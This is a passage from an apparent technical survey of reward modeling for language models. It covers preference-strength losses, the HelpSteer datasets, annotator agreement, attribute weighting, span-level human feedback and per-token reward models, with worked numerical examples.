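The filter can also misclassify an unusual user as careless. Someone whose work suits the weaker model will choose it more often than most people do, and so will appear inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar questions and estimating p separately for each group. Without that step, the filter could discard the people whose judgements the developer could learn most from.

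## Rating the strength of a preference and separate qualities

A preference label from a person or a model shows which answer was preferred, but not by how much or for which qualities. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss therefore treats every pair alike, however large the gap in quality, as *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) points out. The reward model also has to use patterns in similar pairs to infer which qualities decided the choice, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).

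With many labels, a reward model can learn what share of people prefer an answer, but a large share doesn't mean that they prefer it strongly. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, and 75% prefer medical advice that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to advice that omits the warning, because the other 25% don't notice the omission. The fitted rewards differ by 3.89 for the typo and 1.10 for the missing warning, so the typo counts as the worse fault because more people notice it.

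### Three ways to use strength

To find out how much better an answer is, a developer can have annotators choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Meta used this information in its Llama 2 models by adding a margin m to the loss:

−log σ(d − m)

Here d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and m grows with the stated strength. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers that were significantly, clearly, slightly or negligibly better. If d is 1, the loss is 0.31 at m = 0, 0.69 at m = 1 and 2.13 at m = 3, so a strongly preferred answer needs a larger reward difference before the loss becomes small. In the medical example, a margin of 3 on every label raises the fitted difference from 1.10 to about 3.7. The fitted difference for the typo, with a margin of 0, stays at 3.89, so the two faults now count almost equally.

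The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

−m log σ(d)

This has the same effect as including the pair m times in the training data. If every label on the medical pair has a strength of 3, the fitted difference stays at 1.10, because the weight of the labels on both sides triples. But the pair has three times as much influence when the reward model can't fit all its training pairs at once.

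Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced the scaled loss at NVIDIA and compared it with the alternatives in cases like these:

| Predicted difference d | Stated strength m | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

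The margin loss stays high on some pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly, while the scaled loss is highest on the model's serious mistakes. The strength with which a label moves the scores can't exceed 1 under the margin loss, but it can approach m under the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be less affected by annotators' mistakes, since people are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the difference is slight, and the scaled loss gives those labels the least weight.

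With regression, the annotator rates each answer separately, and the reward model learns to predict the rating by minimizing the squared error, (r − rating)². Suppose everyone rates the complete medical advice 4 out of 4. The 75% who notice the omission in the other answer rate it 1, and the rest rate it 4, for an average of 1.75. The fitted difference is 2.25. If everyone rates the typo example 4 both with and without the typo, the fitted difference there is zero. Regression correctly treats the omission as worse than the typo, but it doesn't capture the small preference for the cleaner text.

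A regression score can also be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward. For instance, a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. On the RewardBench answers, the rewards from NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model ranged from about −34 to 3, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

The margin and scaled losses both need a number for "much better". NVIDIA used 3. The reward model INF-ORM was trained with 10 for "much better", 3 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better", and GPT-4o judged the strengths. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three multipliers on answers labelled good, normal or bad, with 10 for a good answer paired with a bad one.

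*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises such numbers as arbitrary and recommends ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that learns them from the data. In its usual form, the model learns a cut-off for each verdict, and the probability of a verdict at least that strong is σ(d − cut-off). If the cut-off for "much better" were 2.5, a difference of 1 would produce that verdict 18% of the time.

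### Scoring five qualities

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer datasets for regression. Annotators give each answer attribute ratings, which are scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the original 2023 dataset, one annotator rated each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per answer and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. On average, 3.41 annotators rated each answer.

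For each item, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped the roughly 10% of items where helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they and their contractor, Scale AI, threw out about half of all the annotations. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each.

They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after clearer instructions and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the final filter. Some of this increase is automatic, because keeping only the three closest scores out of five would raise measured agreement even if people rated at random.

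Reward models trained on the data give stronger evidence that HelpSteer2 improved on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on each dataset, and accuracy on RewardBench was 66.1% with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. Both datasets have the same five attributes, so the rating format alone doesn't make a good reward model. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and answers from stronger models, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra annotators.

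### The same answers with ratings, choices and reasons

The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 answers also chose between the two answers to each prompt. They used the three strengths and wrote down their reasons, and had no option to call a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues released these choices and used them to compare the formats. They combined the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart or averaged out to a tie. This left 6,766 pairs for training. The reward models all started from the same version of Llama 3.1:

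| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Written reasons followed by a choice | 88.1% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Ratings and choices performed about equally well, as long as the reward model used the strength of the choices. The difference of 0.3 points is too small to show which is better. When the researchers removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the best score in the table fell by more than that, from 93.7% to 93.3%. They also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences of a point or less are uncertain.

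Training on ratings first and choices second worked best, probably because the choices contain information that the ratings lack. In 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. When the researchers replaced the choices with pairs derived from the ratings, the second round of training brought no gain (92.9%).

The researchers used the written reasons to train a model to write an explanation and then name the better answer. The model did better when they trained it to give only the verdict (90.0%). This may be more because the reasons were free text and the dataset was small than because the reasons lacked value. In *EnGRICH*, by contrast, training on human-written critiques improved the reward model.

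The reasons also suggest what annotators looked for. A language model classified 78% of them as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness, 24% verbosity and only 6% stylistic traits such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But people who trust a confident answer too much are unlikely to give its confidence as a reason, because they probably don't realize it influenced them.

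### When ratings and choices disagree

In the HelpSteer2 data, choices match ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much less consistency. People rated answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose between pairs of the same answers. Their choices disagreed with their ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers instead, its choices and ratings disagreed in 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons.

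These figures sound worse than they are, because a comparison counted as inconsistent if the annotator rated two answers equally and then picked one as better. With three possible outcomes, two sets of random verdicts would disagree about 67% of the time. The answers in inconsistently judged pairs also tended to be closer in quality. But Bansal and colleagues found that people sometimes used different standards for the two tasks. They gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

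A simple remedy is to have the same person judge both answers in one sitting. HelpSteer2 annotators rated the two answers one after the other, and early tests suggested that this made the scores better calibrated. They gave their preferences immediately afterwards, which helps explain the high correlation. This may also make the improvement look larger than it is, because someone who has just given scores of 4 and 2 will want their preference to match.

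The disagreement also affects how researchers compare training methods. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, used each for best-of-n, and found that the model whose training format matched the evaluation seemed better. When human evaluators made choices, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate over the base model by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When human evaluators gave ratings, the model trained on choices improved it by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

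The NVIDIA results show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues trained policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. One policy learned from the actual choices and another from pairs derived from the ratings. The policy trained on choices scored higher on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares two answers (52.8 against 47.7), and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses comparisons (40.4 against 32.6). But the two were nearly equal on MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks each answer out of 10 (8.66 against 8.61). MT-Bench has only 160 prompts, so it may be too small to show a real difference. Still, RewardBench also tests choices between answers, so it may slightly favour reward models trained on choices.

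### People use scales differently

A lenient annotator might give two answers 4 and 3 where a strict one gives them 2 and 1. This difference doesn't affect a direct comparison, because both annotators prefer the same answer, but it does matter when they have to rate how strong their preference is. To prevent this, HelpSteer2-Preference defined each strength in its instructions. Annotators were to use "much better" if only one answer was correct, and "slightly better" only if the answers followed instructions equally well and were equally correct. Even so, the raw agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only 0.49.

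Filtering raised that figure to 0.88 and also improved the reward model. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, RewardBench accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every annotation instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem on a larger scale. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science, programming and languages, compared 40,476 pairs of answers. On general, science and programming questions, they most often called one answer "better", while on questions in languages other than English, their ratings clustered around a tie. The scaled loss gives the same pair twice as much weight when one group calls an answer "better" as when another group calls it "slightly better".

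The researchers suggest that the contractor may be responsible, because Scale AI supplied the English-language annotators and the company Translated supplied the others. They also suggest that the multilingual questions, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose verdicts clustered around a tie, and the programming questions came from the same older collection.

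If annotators can't use a strength scale consistently, a developer could avoid the scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes setting margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. This requires annotators to think about two pairs at once, but they no longer need to agree on what "much better" means.

### One impression, several scores

Someone who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, including qualities they haven't checked. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It would make attribute ratings less useful, because five scores that all reflect one impression contain little more information than a single score. These are the agreement between annotators on each quality in HelpSteer2 and its correlation with helpfulness:

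| Quality | Agreement (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Scores for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues argue that almost all the answers were coherent, so whether an answer was right mostly decided whether it was helpful. Their explanation doesn't rely on a halo effect, and the low correlation for verbosity supports it to some extent, since annotators clearly didn't give every quality the same score. But the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues overlooked factual errors in assertive answers, so a favourable impression can influence a rating of correctness.

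Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting factual errors into otherwise identical answers and measuring how far the correctness ratings fall. They could also have different people rate different qualities, so that no single impression affects both scores, but the HelpSteer papers do neither.

Rating several qualities should in theory stop a reward model from scoring answers higher just because they are long, because the model learns to predict verbosity separately. In the controlled comparison, however, a model trained on helpfulness alone was slightly more accurate (93.0%) than one trained on all five qualities (92.4%). The extra ratings did give the developer more information about each answer.

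### Choosing the weights

A developer who collects five scores usually has to combine them into one reward. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. An answer that scores 3, 4 and 4 on these qualities gets 6.95, and one that scores 4, 3 and 4 gets 6.80, so the more correct answer wins. Swapping the weights for helpfulness and correctness would reverse the result. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated the good answers from the bad ones on RewardBench prompts. The people who built that benchmark therefore indirectly decided how much correctness should count.

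Asking for a single choice still requires deciding how to rank the qualities. HelpSteer2-Preference told annotators to prioritize instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to pick the shorter answer if everything else was equal. The same annotators would have produced different labels if the order had been different.

Using strength also changes how much each person's opinion counts. Suppose 60 people find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. The ordinary loss favours A, but the scaled loss favours B because it gives A a total weight of 60 and B a total weight of 120. Neither result is a neutral summary of what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons reflects a rule for combining opinions, and that this rule depends on the sampling, the label format and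 the loss.

Developers can leave some of the decision to users. HelpSteer2 used a technique called SteerLM to train models to write answers with requested attribute scores, so a user could ask for a correct answer with low verbosity. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to test how well a model can match different combinations of the five qualities.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward functions and train a separate policy on each. They want the share of reward functions that prefer response A over response B to match the share of annotators who do. A single reward function can only rank A above or below B. If 60% of annotators prefer A, ranking A first amounts to predicting that 100% prefer it, which gives a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Five equally weighted functions, three of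 which prefer A, have no error on that pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. In their experiments, small sets of learned reward functions had a lower error than the best possible single function.

Their method depends on the disagreements that NVIDIA filtered out. HelpSteer2-Preference left out the 10% of pairs with the widest spread of opinion, and then another 22% whose ratings averaged to a tie. Filtering by spread raised accuracy on RewardBench, but every RewardBench pair has one official right answer, so the benchmark can't show whether the filter removed mistakes or minority views.

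### Effects on trained policies

In the controlled comparison, using the strength of preferences raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, but it made almost no difference to the policies that Wang and colleagues trained with DPO. Policies trained with the ordinary, margin and scaled versions of the loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. All three scored slightly below the starting model's 55.7, though they beat it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so a more accurate one might still have led to better policies, but Wang and colleagues did not test this by training policies against the ordinary, margin and scaled reward models.

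They did train policies against an adjusted version of their best reward model, which scored 94.1% on RewardBench. The policy trained with PPO reached 58.6 on Arena Hard, while the one trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 85.0. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered far more here than any choice between label formats. PPO training with the earlier HelpSteer2 reward model, which combined attribute ratings using the weights above, had raised a policy's Arena Hard score only from 39.6 to 39.9 and lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60% to 56%.

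The policies trained with HelpSteer3-Preference improved much more, but not in the order that the reward models' accuracy would suggest. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on the English-language pairs, one trained on the multilingual pairs and an older one based on HelpSteer2-Preference. JudgeBench, in the table below, tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

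| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| Older | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 3,558 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench accuracy produced the weakest of the three trained policies. This may be partly because each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual policy trained on questions in other languages but was evaluated mostly in English. It also trained for fewer steps than the English policy.

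The English reward model produced the best scores and the longest answers. In its training data, the preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than the others, but the policy trained with it learned to write answers more than three times as long as before. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the policy added a guide to the notation, a list of software and advice on composing.

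Wang and colleagues think beginners may find such additions useful. Longer answers may also have raised the scores, since AI judges often favour length. In this study, they replaced AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, with a benchmark of harder questions, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 62.4 to 87.0 reflects better answers.

Stronger optimisation may also cause problems. When the researchers trained the policy against the English reward model with a larger step size, the policy collapsed after about 140 steps. They got their result with a step size less than half as large.

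## Marking the passages that are wrong

The policy trained with HelpSteer3-Preference tripled the length of its answers, but each answer received only one score. If an answer contained a folk tune, a guide to the notation and a list of software, the score didn't show which part was responsible for it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Attribute ratings only partly solve it, because a correctness score of 2 out of 4 doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

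Annotators can often point to the sentence that made them reject an answer. A span label records this as a mark on a stretch of text, with a note of what is wrong or right with it.

### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of span labels in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used questions that need a paragraph-length answer and come with Wikipedia passages containing the facts. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model far smaller than today's chatbots, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then had it answer the remaining questions and hired 15 crowdworkers, chosen from about 70 applicants, to mark the mistakes.

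Each worker saw the question, the passages, a human-written reference answer and the model's answer. They highlighted the shortest stretch of the model's answer that contained a mistake and labeled it irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, impossible to verify from the passages, or incoherent. If the text was inconsistent with the passages, they also entered the number of the passage sentence that contradicted it. Then they listed any passage sentences whose information was missing from the answer, and wrote a corrected version.

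The researchers merged these labels into three categories and trained a separate reward model for each:

1. The relevance model checks each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.
2. The factual model checks each sentence for false or unverifiable claims.
3. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score for how much of the needed information it contains.

They chose these lengths after having two workers mark each of 300 answers. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on 83% of clauses for the first category and 92% of sentences for the second. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether the answer was complete, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because workers called 75% of all answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

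### Rewards within an answer

In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives its reward at the last token. Wu and colleagues instead paid a reward at the end of every clause and sentence, using

reward at position t = Σ (weight of category × score of its segment ending at t) − drift penalty

The relevance and factual models score a segment +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The completeness model has no fixed scale, and its score counts only at the end of the answer. The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The drift penalty is the usual one for moving away from the starting model.

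Suppose someone asks how altitude affects boiling, and the policy writes: "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. It therefore takes longer to come to the boil. Food takes longer to cook because the boiling water is cooler." The second sentence is false. Suppose also that all three sentences are relevant, the completeness score is 1, and three-quarters of the policy's sentences are usually true. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

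| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward | Expected reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | 0.8 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Second | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 | 0.55 | −0.75 |
| Third | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Whole answer | | | | 1.7 | 1.95 | −0.25 |

If the only reward is a final score of 1.7, which is 0.25 lower than expected, training makes all three sentences less likely, including the two true ones. With a reward after each sentence, training can make the false sentence less likely and the true ones more likely.

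The difference is smaller than the table suggests. PPO passes part of each surprise back to earlier words, so the first sentence is partly penalized for the second. PPO also trains a value model, which estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. A good value model would lower its estimate after the false sentence even if the reward came only at the end. A single score can also teach the policy to avoid the false claim, because answers containing it score worse on average, but this takes more examples.

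Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of timing in a separate experiment on toxic language. They scored GPT-2's text with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One policy received a single reward for the whole text, equal to one minus its toxicity. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in the text's toxicity since the previous sentence. The per-sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two policies had essentially the same goal.

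The researchers sampled four texts per prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also reduced toxicity faster. The same detector provided the rewards and the test scores, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each policy. Still, the result suggests that giving the same reward earlier can help, and the method needed no span labels.

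### Span labels against preference labels

To compare span labels with preference labels, Wu and colleagues had the same workers compare four answers to each question, two at a time. The six comparisons took about six minutes in total, as long as marking up a single answer. The researchers then trained one policy on each kind of feedback and had the workers judge both policies' answers to 200 new questions.

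The policy trained on span labels made fewer errors in all three categories. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevant and repetitive text more common.

Overall preferences were much closer. Workers preferred the answer from the policy trained on span labels on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the other answer on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Span labels clearly reduced the errors they described, but the experiment doesn't show that people liked the answers better overall.

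The preference labels may also have been unusually hard to learn from. The reward model trained on them ranked only 57.2% of held-out pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs, but an algorithm had built those pairs from the workers' corrections, which may have made them more predictable. With a better preference reward model, the advantage of span labels might have been smaller.

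### Changing the weights

A developer who has three reward models must also decide how much each one counts. Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the relevance model and kept the other two fixed. The first three measures below come from the reward models themselves:

| Relevance weight | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Length compared with the default |
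|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 (default) | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 111% |

A higher relevance weight made answers shorter and more direct, but less factual and less complete. The researchers suggest that the relevance model discourages the policy from using background information in the passages, which is often accurate and sometimes needed.

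The reward formula points to another reason. A true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses earns 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight once for each clause. Its net reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so at 0.2 the policy gains reward by padding the answer with irrelevant facts. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer, largely because the policy copied text from the passages.

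Rewarding each segment creates a new way for the policy to exploit the reward, because the total depends on how many segments the policy writes. A developer could divide the total by the number of segments, but the policy could then raise its average by leaving out sentences it was less likely to get right.

### From marked passages to better answers

Marked passages can also guide a rewrite. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators read two answers to each question, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer.

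The same Llama model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. If an annotator disliked three passages, this produced four versions of the answer and three preference labels, each favouring a version over the one before it. The annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers, or 4.7 per answer, and only 145 they liked.

The researchers trained copies of the model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and compared the copies' answers. They report the results as Elo scores, which work like Bradley–Terry rewards on a different scale. A gap of 400 points means the odds are ten to one that the higher-scoring model's answer is preferred.

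| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, imitated | 1377 | 1353 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

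The best model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on annotators' choices, which means that human judges would prefer the best model about 73% of the time. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on 263 comparisons across all seven models, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a clearer advantage.

Training on 277 pairs of successive versions worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. CH-Wang and colleagues infer that marking even one passage per answer can be enough. That would save time, but the annotators had marked every passage they wanted to, and the rewriting model saw all their feedback at once. Many of the 277 pairs also came from late in the sequence, after the model had fixed other passages. Training on only the first rewrite of each answer is closer to using one mark per answer, and the resulting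 model scored about 100 points below the best model with human judges and nearly 200 below with the AI judge. One mark per answer seems to work better than a choice between two answers, but it may not work as well as several marks.

Marking passages added only 9% to the time annotators spent on each pair of answers, because most of that time went on reading. They took 455 seconds per pair when they marked passages and chose a winner, and 419 seconds when they only chose a winner.

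However, the annotators agreed only moderately when choosing between answers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), and their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The researchers treat this as a sign of varied preferences, since nobody had to mark every flaw and annotators might have accepted one another's marks. The workers in the earlier study had the more concrete task of finding every error that the passages could confirm, but even they disagreed on exact boundaries. A developer training a reward model on span labels therefore needs narrow definitions and whole clauses or sentences as units. Exact boundaries matter less for rewriting, because the model can change the surrounding text as well.

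The researchers did not test training on revisions made without the human marks. The rewriting model might have improved its answers if simply asked to revise them, without being told where or why, so the study does not show how much the marks themselves contributed.

Pairs of nearly identical answers can also destabilise training. DPO on successive versions sometimes made the model degenerate badly. The researchers got their results with a variant designed for closely matched pairs.

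### When more detail does not help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that finer feedback can produce a worse reward model. They used about 5,000 images that AI models had generated from written prompts. Nine people had rated how satisfied they were with each image, and the average rating was the coarse feedback. For the fine feedback, AI models scored each image on up to twelve attributes. Eight were about the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny, and four were about how well it matched the nouns, verbs, adjectives and relations in the prompt.

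One reward model predicted people's ratings directly from the image and prompt. The others first predicted the attributes and then combined them into an overall rating. The direct model was more accurate for the same number of images. Its lead was larger for the same budget, because the researchers assumed that each attribute costs as much as an overall rating.

The advantage did not carry over to choosing new images. When people compared the images selected by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. Finer feedback therefore made little difference to image selection, despite the extra effort it required.

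The researchers suspected they had measured the wrong attributes, so they designed a second test in which they knew the right ones. They made up a rule that labeled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned these three attributes did better than one that learned only the good-or-bad label. Adding other attributes made little difference, but using only the wrong attributes sharply reduced accuracy.

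A reward model based on a list of attributes can't use anything the list leaves out, while one trained on overall ratings can learn whatever influenced those ratings. If people like an image for its composition and no attribute covers composition, the attribute-based model misses it. Span labels could have the same problem. For example, the three categories that Wu and colleagues used would miss a rude sentence if it was true and relevant.

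These experiments are only indirect evidence about span labels. The detailed scores came from AI models rather than people, they covered whole images rather than marked regions, and the method of combining them may have been too simple. The experiments also show that the effort required depends on the kind of detail. Comparing images on all eight visual attributes took people about three and a half times as long as making one overall comparison, and they were unsure whether an image was funny 98.6% of the time. Marking a passage takes less effort because the annotator has already read it.

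### Finding the error without a mark

A reward model could in principle learn from ordinary preference labels where an answer goes wrong, which would make span labels unnecessary. If answers containing a certain false claim lose most of their comparisons, the model can learn to lower its score as soon as the claim appears.

Ordinary reward models don't reliably identify which passages are wrong, because training uses only the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested them by having them pick the better of two answers after reading half of each. The model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 92.6% when it read the full answers.

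Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two terms to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If r(k) is the score after k tokens, they are

0.1 × Σ (r(k − 1) − r(k))² + 0.01 × Σ (r(k) − r(final))²

The first term pulls each score towards the next one, and the second pulls each score towards the final one. Training treats the later score in each pair as fixed, so the final score doesn't drift towards the earlier ones.

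Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error, so after training, the score partway through an answer should be close to the average final score of answers that begin that way. Suppose half of the answers with a certain opening get a reward of 2 and half get −1. The score after the opening should be 0.5. If the next sentence is false and answers containing it average −1, the score falls by 1.5 at that sentence. The rises and falls over the whole answer add up to the final score, so each token gets its own share of the reward.

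The new reward model reached 84.7% accuracy on half-answers with the same base model, and 92.5% on full ones. With a larger base model, it reached 88.9% on half-answers. In one test, it scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the 10.

The evidence that the method can locate errors reliably is weaker. A model can predict from half an answer whether that answer will win without identifying which sentence is wrong. ProcessBench tests error location directly, because it requires the model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The method scored 44.9 on it when the reward model was trained on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers, but 23.7 when it was trained on general preference labels. A model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, though it also started from a base model specialised in mathematics.

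A drop in the score also doesn't always mean that the text is wrong. When scoring an answer to a question about the capital of Italy, the reward model lowered its score at the words "It is" and raised it again at "Rome". It had learned that answers with filler words tend to score worse. Nikulkov points out that these scores predict how an answer will turn out rather than measure the quality of the text so far.

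The trained policy did not improve either. Nikulkov used the new model in PPO both to give the final reward and to estimate the value of partial answers. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy 33.7% of the time and an ordinary one 34.3%. The most efficient version did use 27% less memory and take 19% less time per training step. Nikulkov still gave the reward only at the end of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a reward for each token.

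Scores derived from whole-answer labels can only divide up a reward that the labels already support. If annotators overlook a false sentence because it sounds confident, and so prefer the answer containing it, their label doesn't train the reward model to lower its score at that sentence. Span labels add information if searching for errors leads annotators to notice ones they would miss when comparing whole answers. Searching isn't always enough, as Hosking and colleagues found with their crowdworkers. Wu and colleagues gave their workers passages to check against, which probably helped.

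Researchers could also use human span labels to test a reward model. A few hundred carefully marked answers would show whether the model's score falls at the passages that people consider wrong. This would take much less work than marking a whole training set, which Nikulkov considers too laborious at the scale of modern training.

A language model can also do the marking. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a dataset of about 109,000 answer pairs. For each pair, a large model lists the differences between the answers, quotes the relevant passages and picks a winner. The researchers discard an example if a quotation doesn't match the answer word for word, or if the verdict contradicts the existing label. The first check catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still come with a mistaken criticism. The second check discards a correct verdict if the existing label is wrong.

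### Faults that no passage contains

Some faults aren't in any single passage. In the medical advice that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, every sentence may be true and relevant, so an annotator has nothing to highlight. Two sentences can also be reasonable separately but contradict each other, and an answer can be far too long even if every sentence in it is useful.

Omissions were common in the answers that Wu and colleagues collected. Of the passage sentences that workers listed as missing, 31% contained part of the actual answer and another 42% contained important background. To train the completeness model, the researchers identified the passage sentences that each worker's corrected answer drew on. They then compared pairs of new model-generated answers and labeled the one that covered those sentences better as the winner. This worked because the passages contained everything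 a good answer needed, but nobody has a comparable source for open-ended advice.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information appropriately, records omissions without marking passages. Annotators say whether each answer leaves out information the task requires and describe in their own words what is missing. They also choose the better of two answers and explain why.

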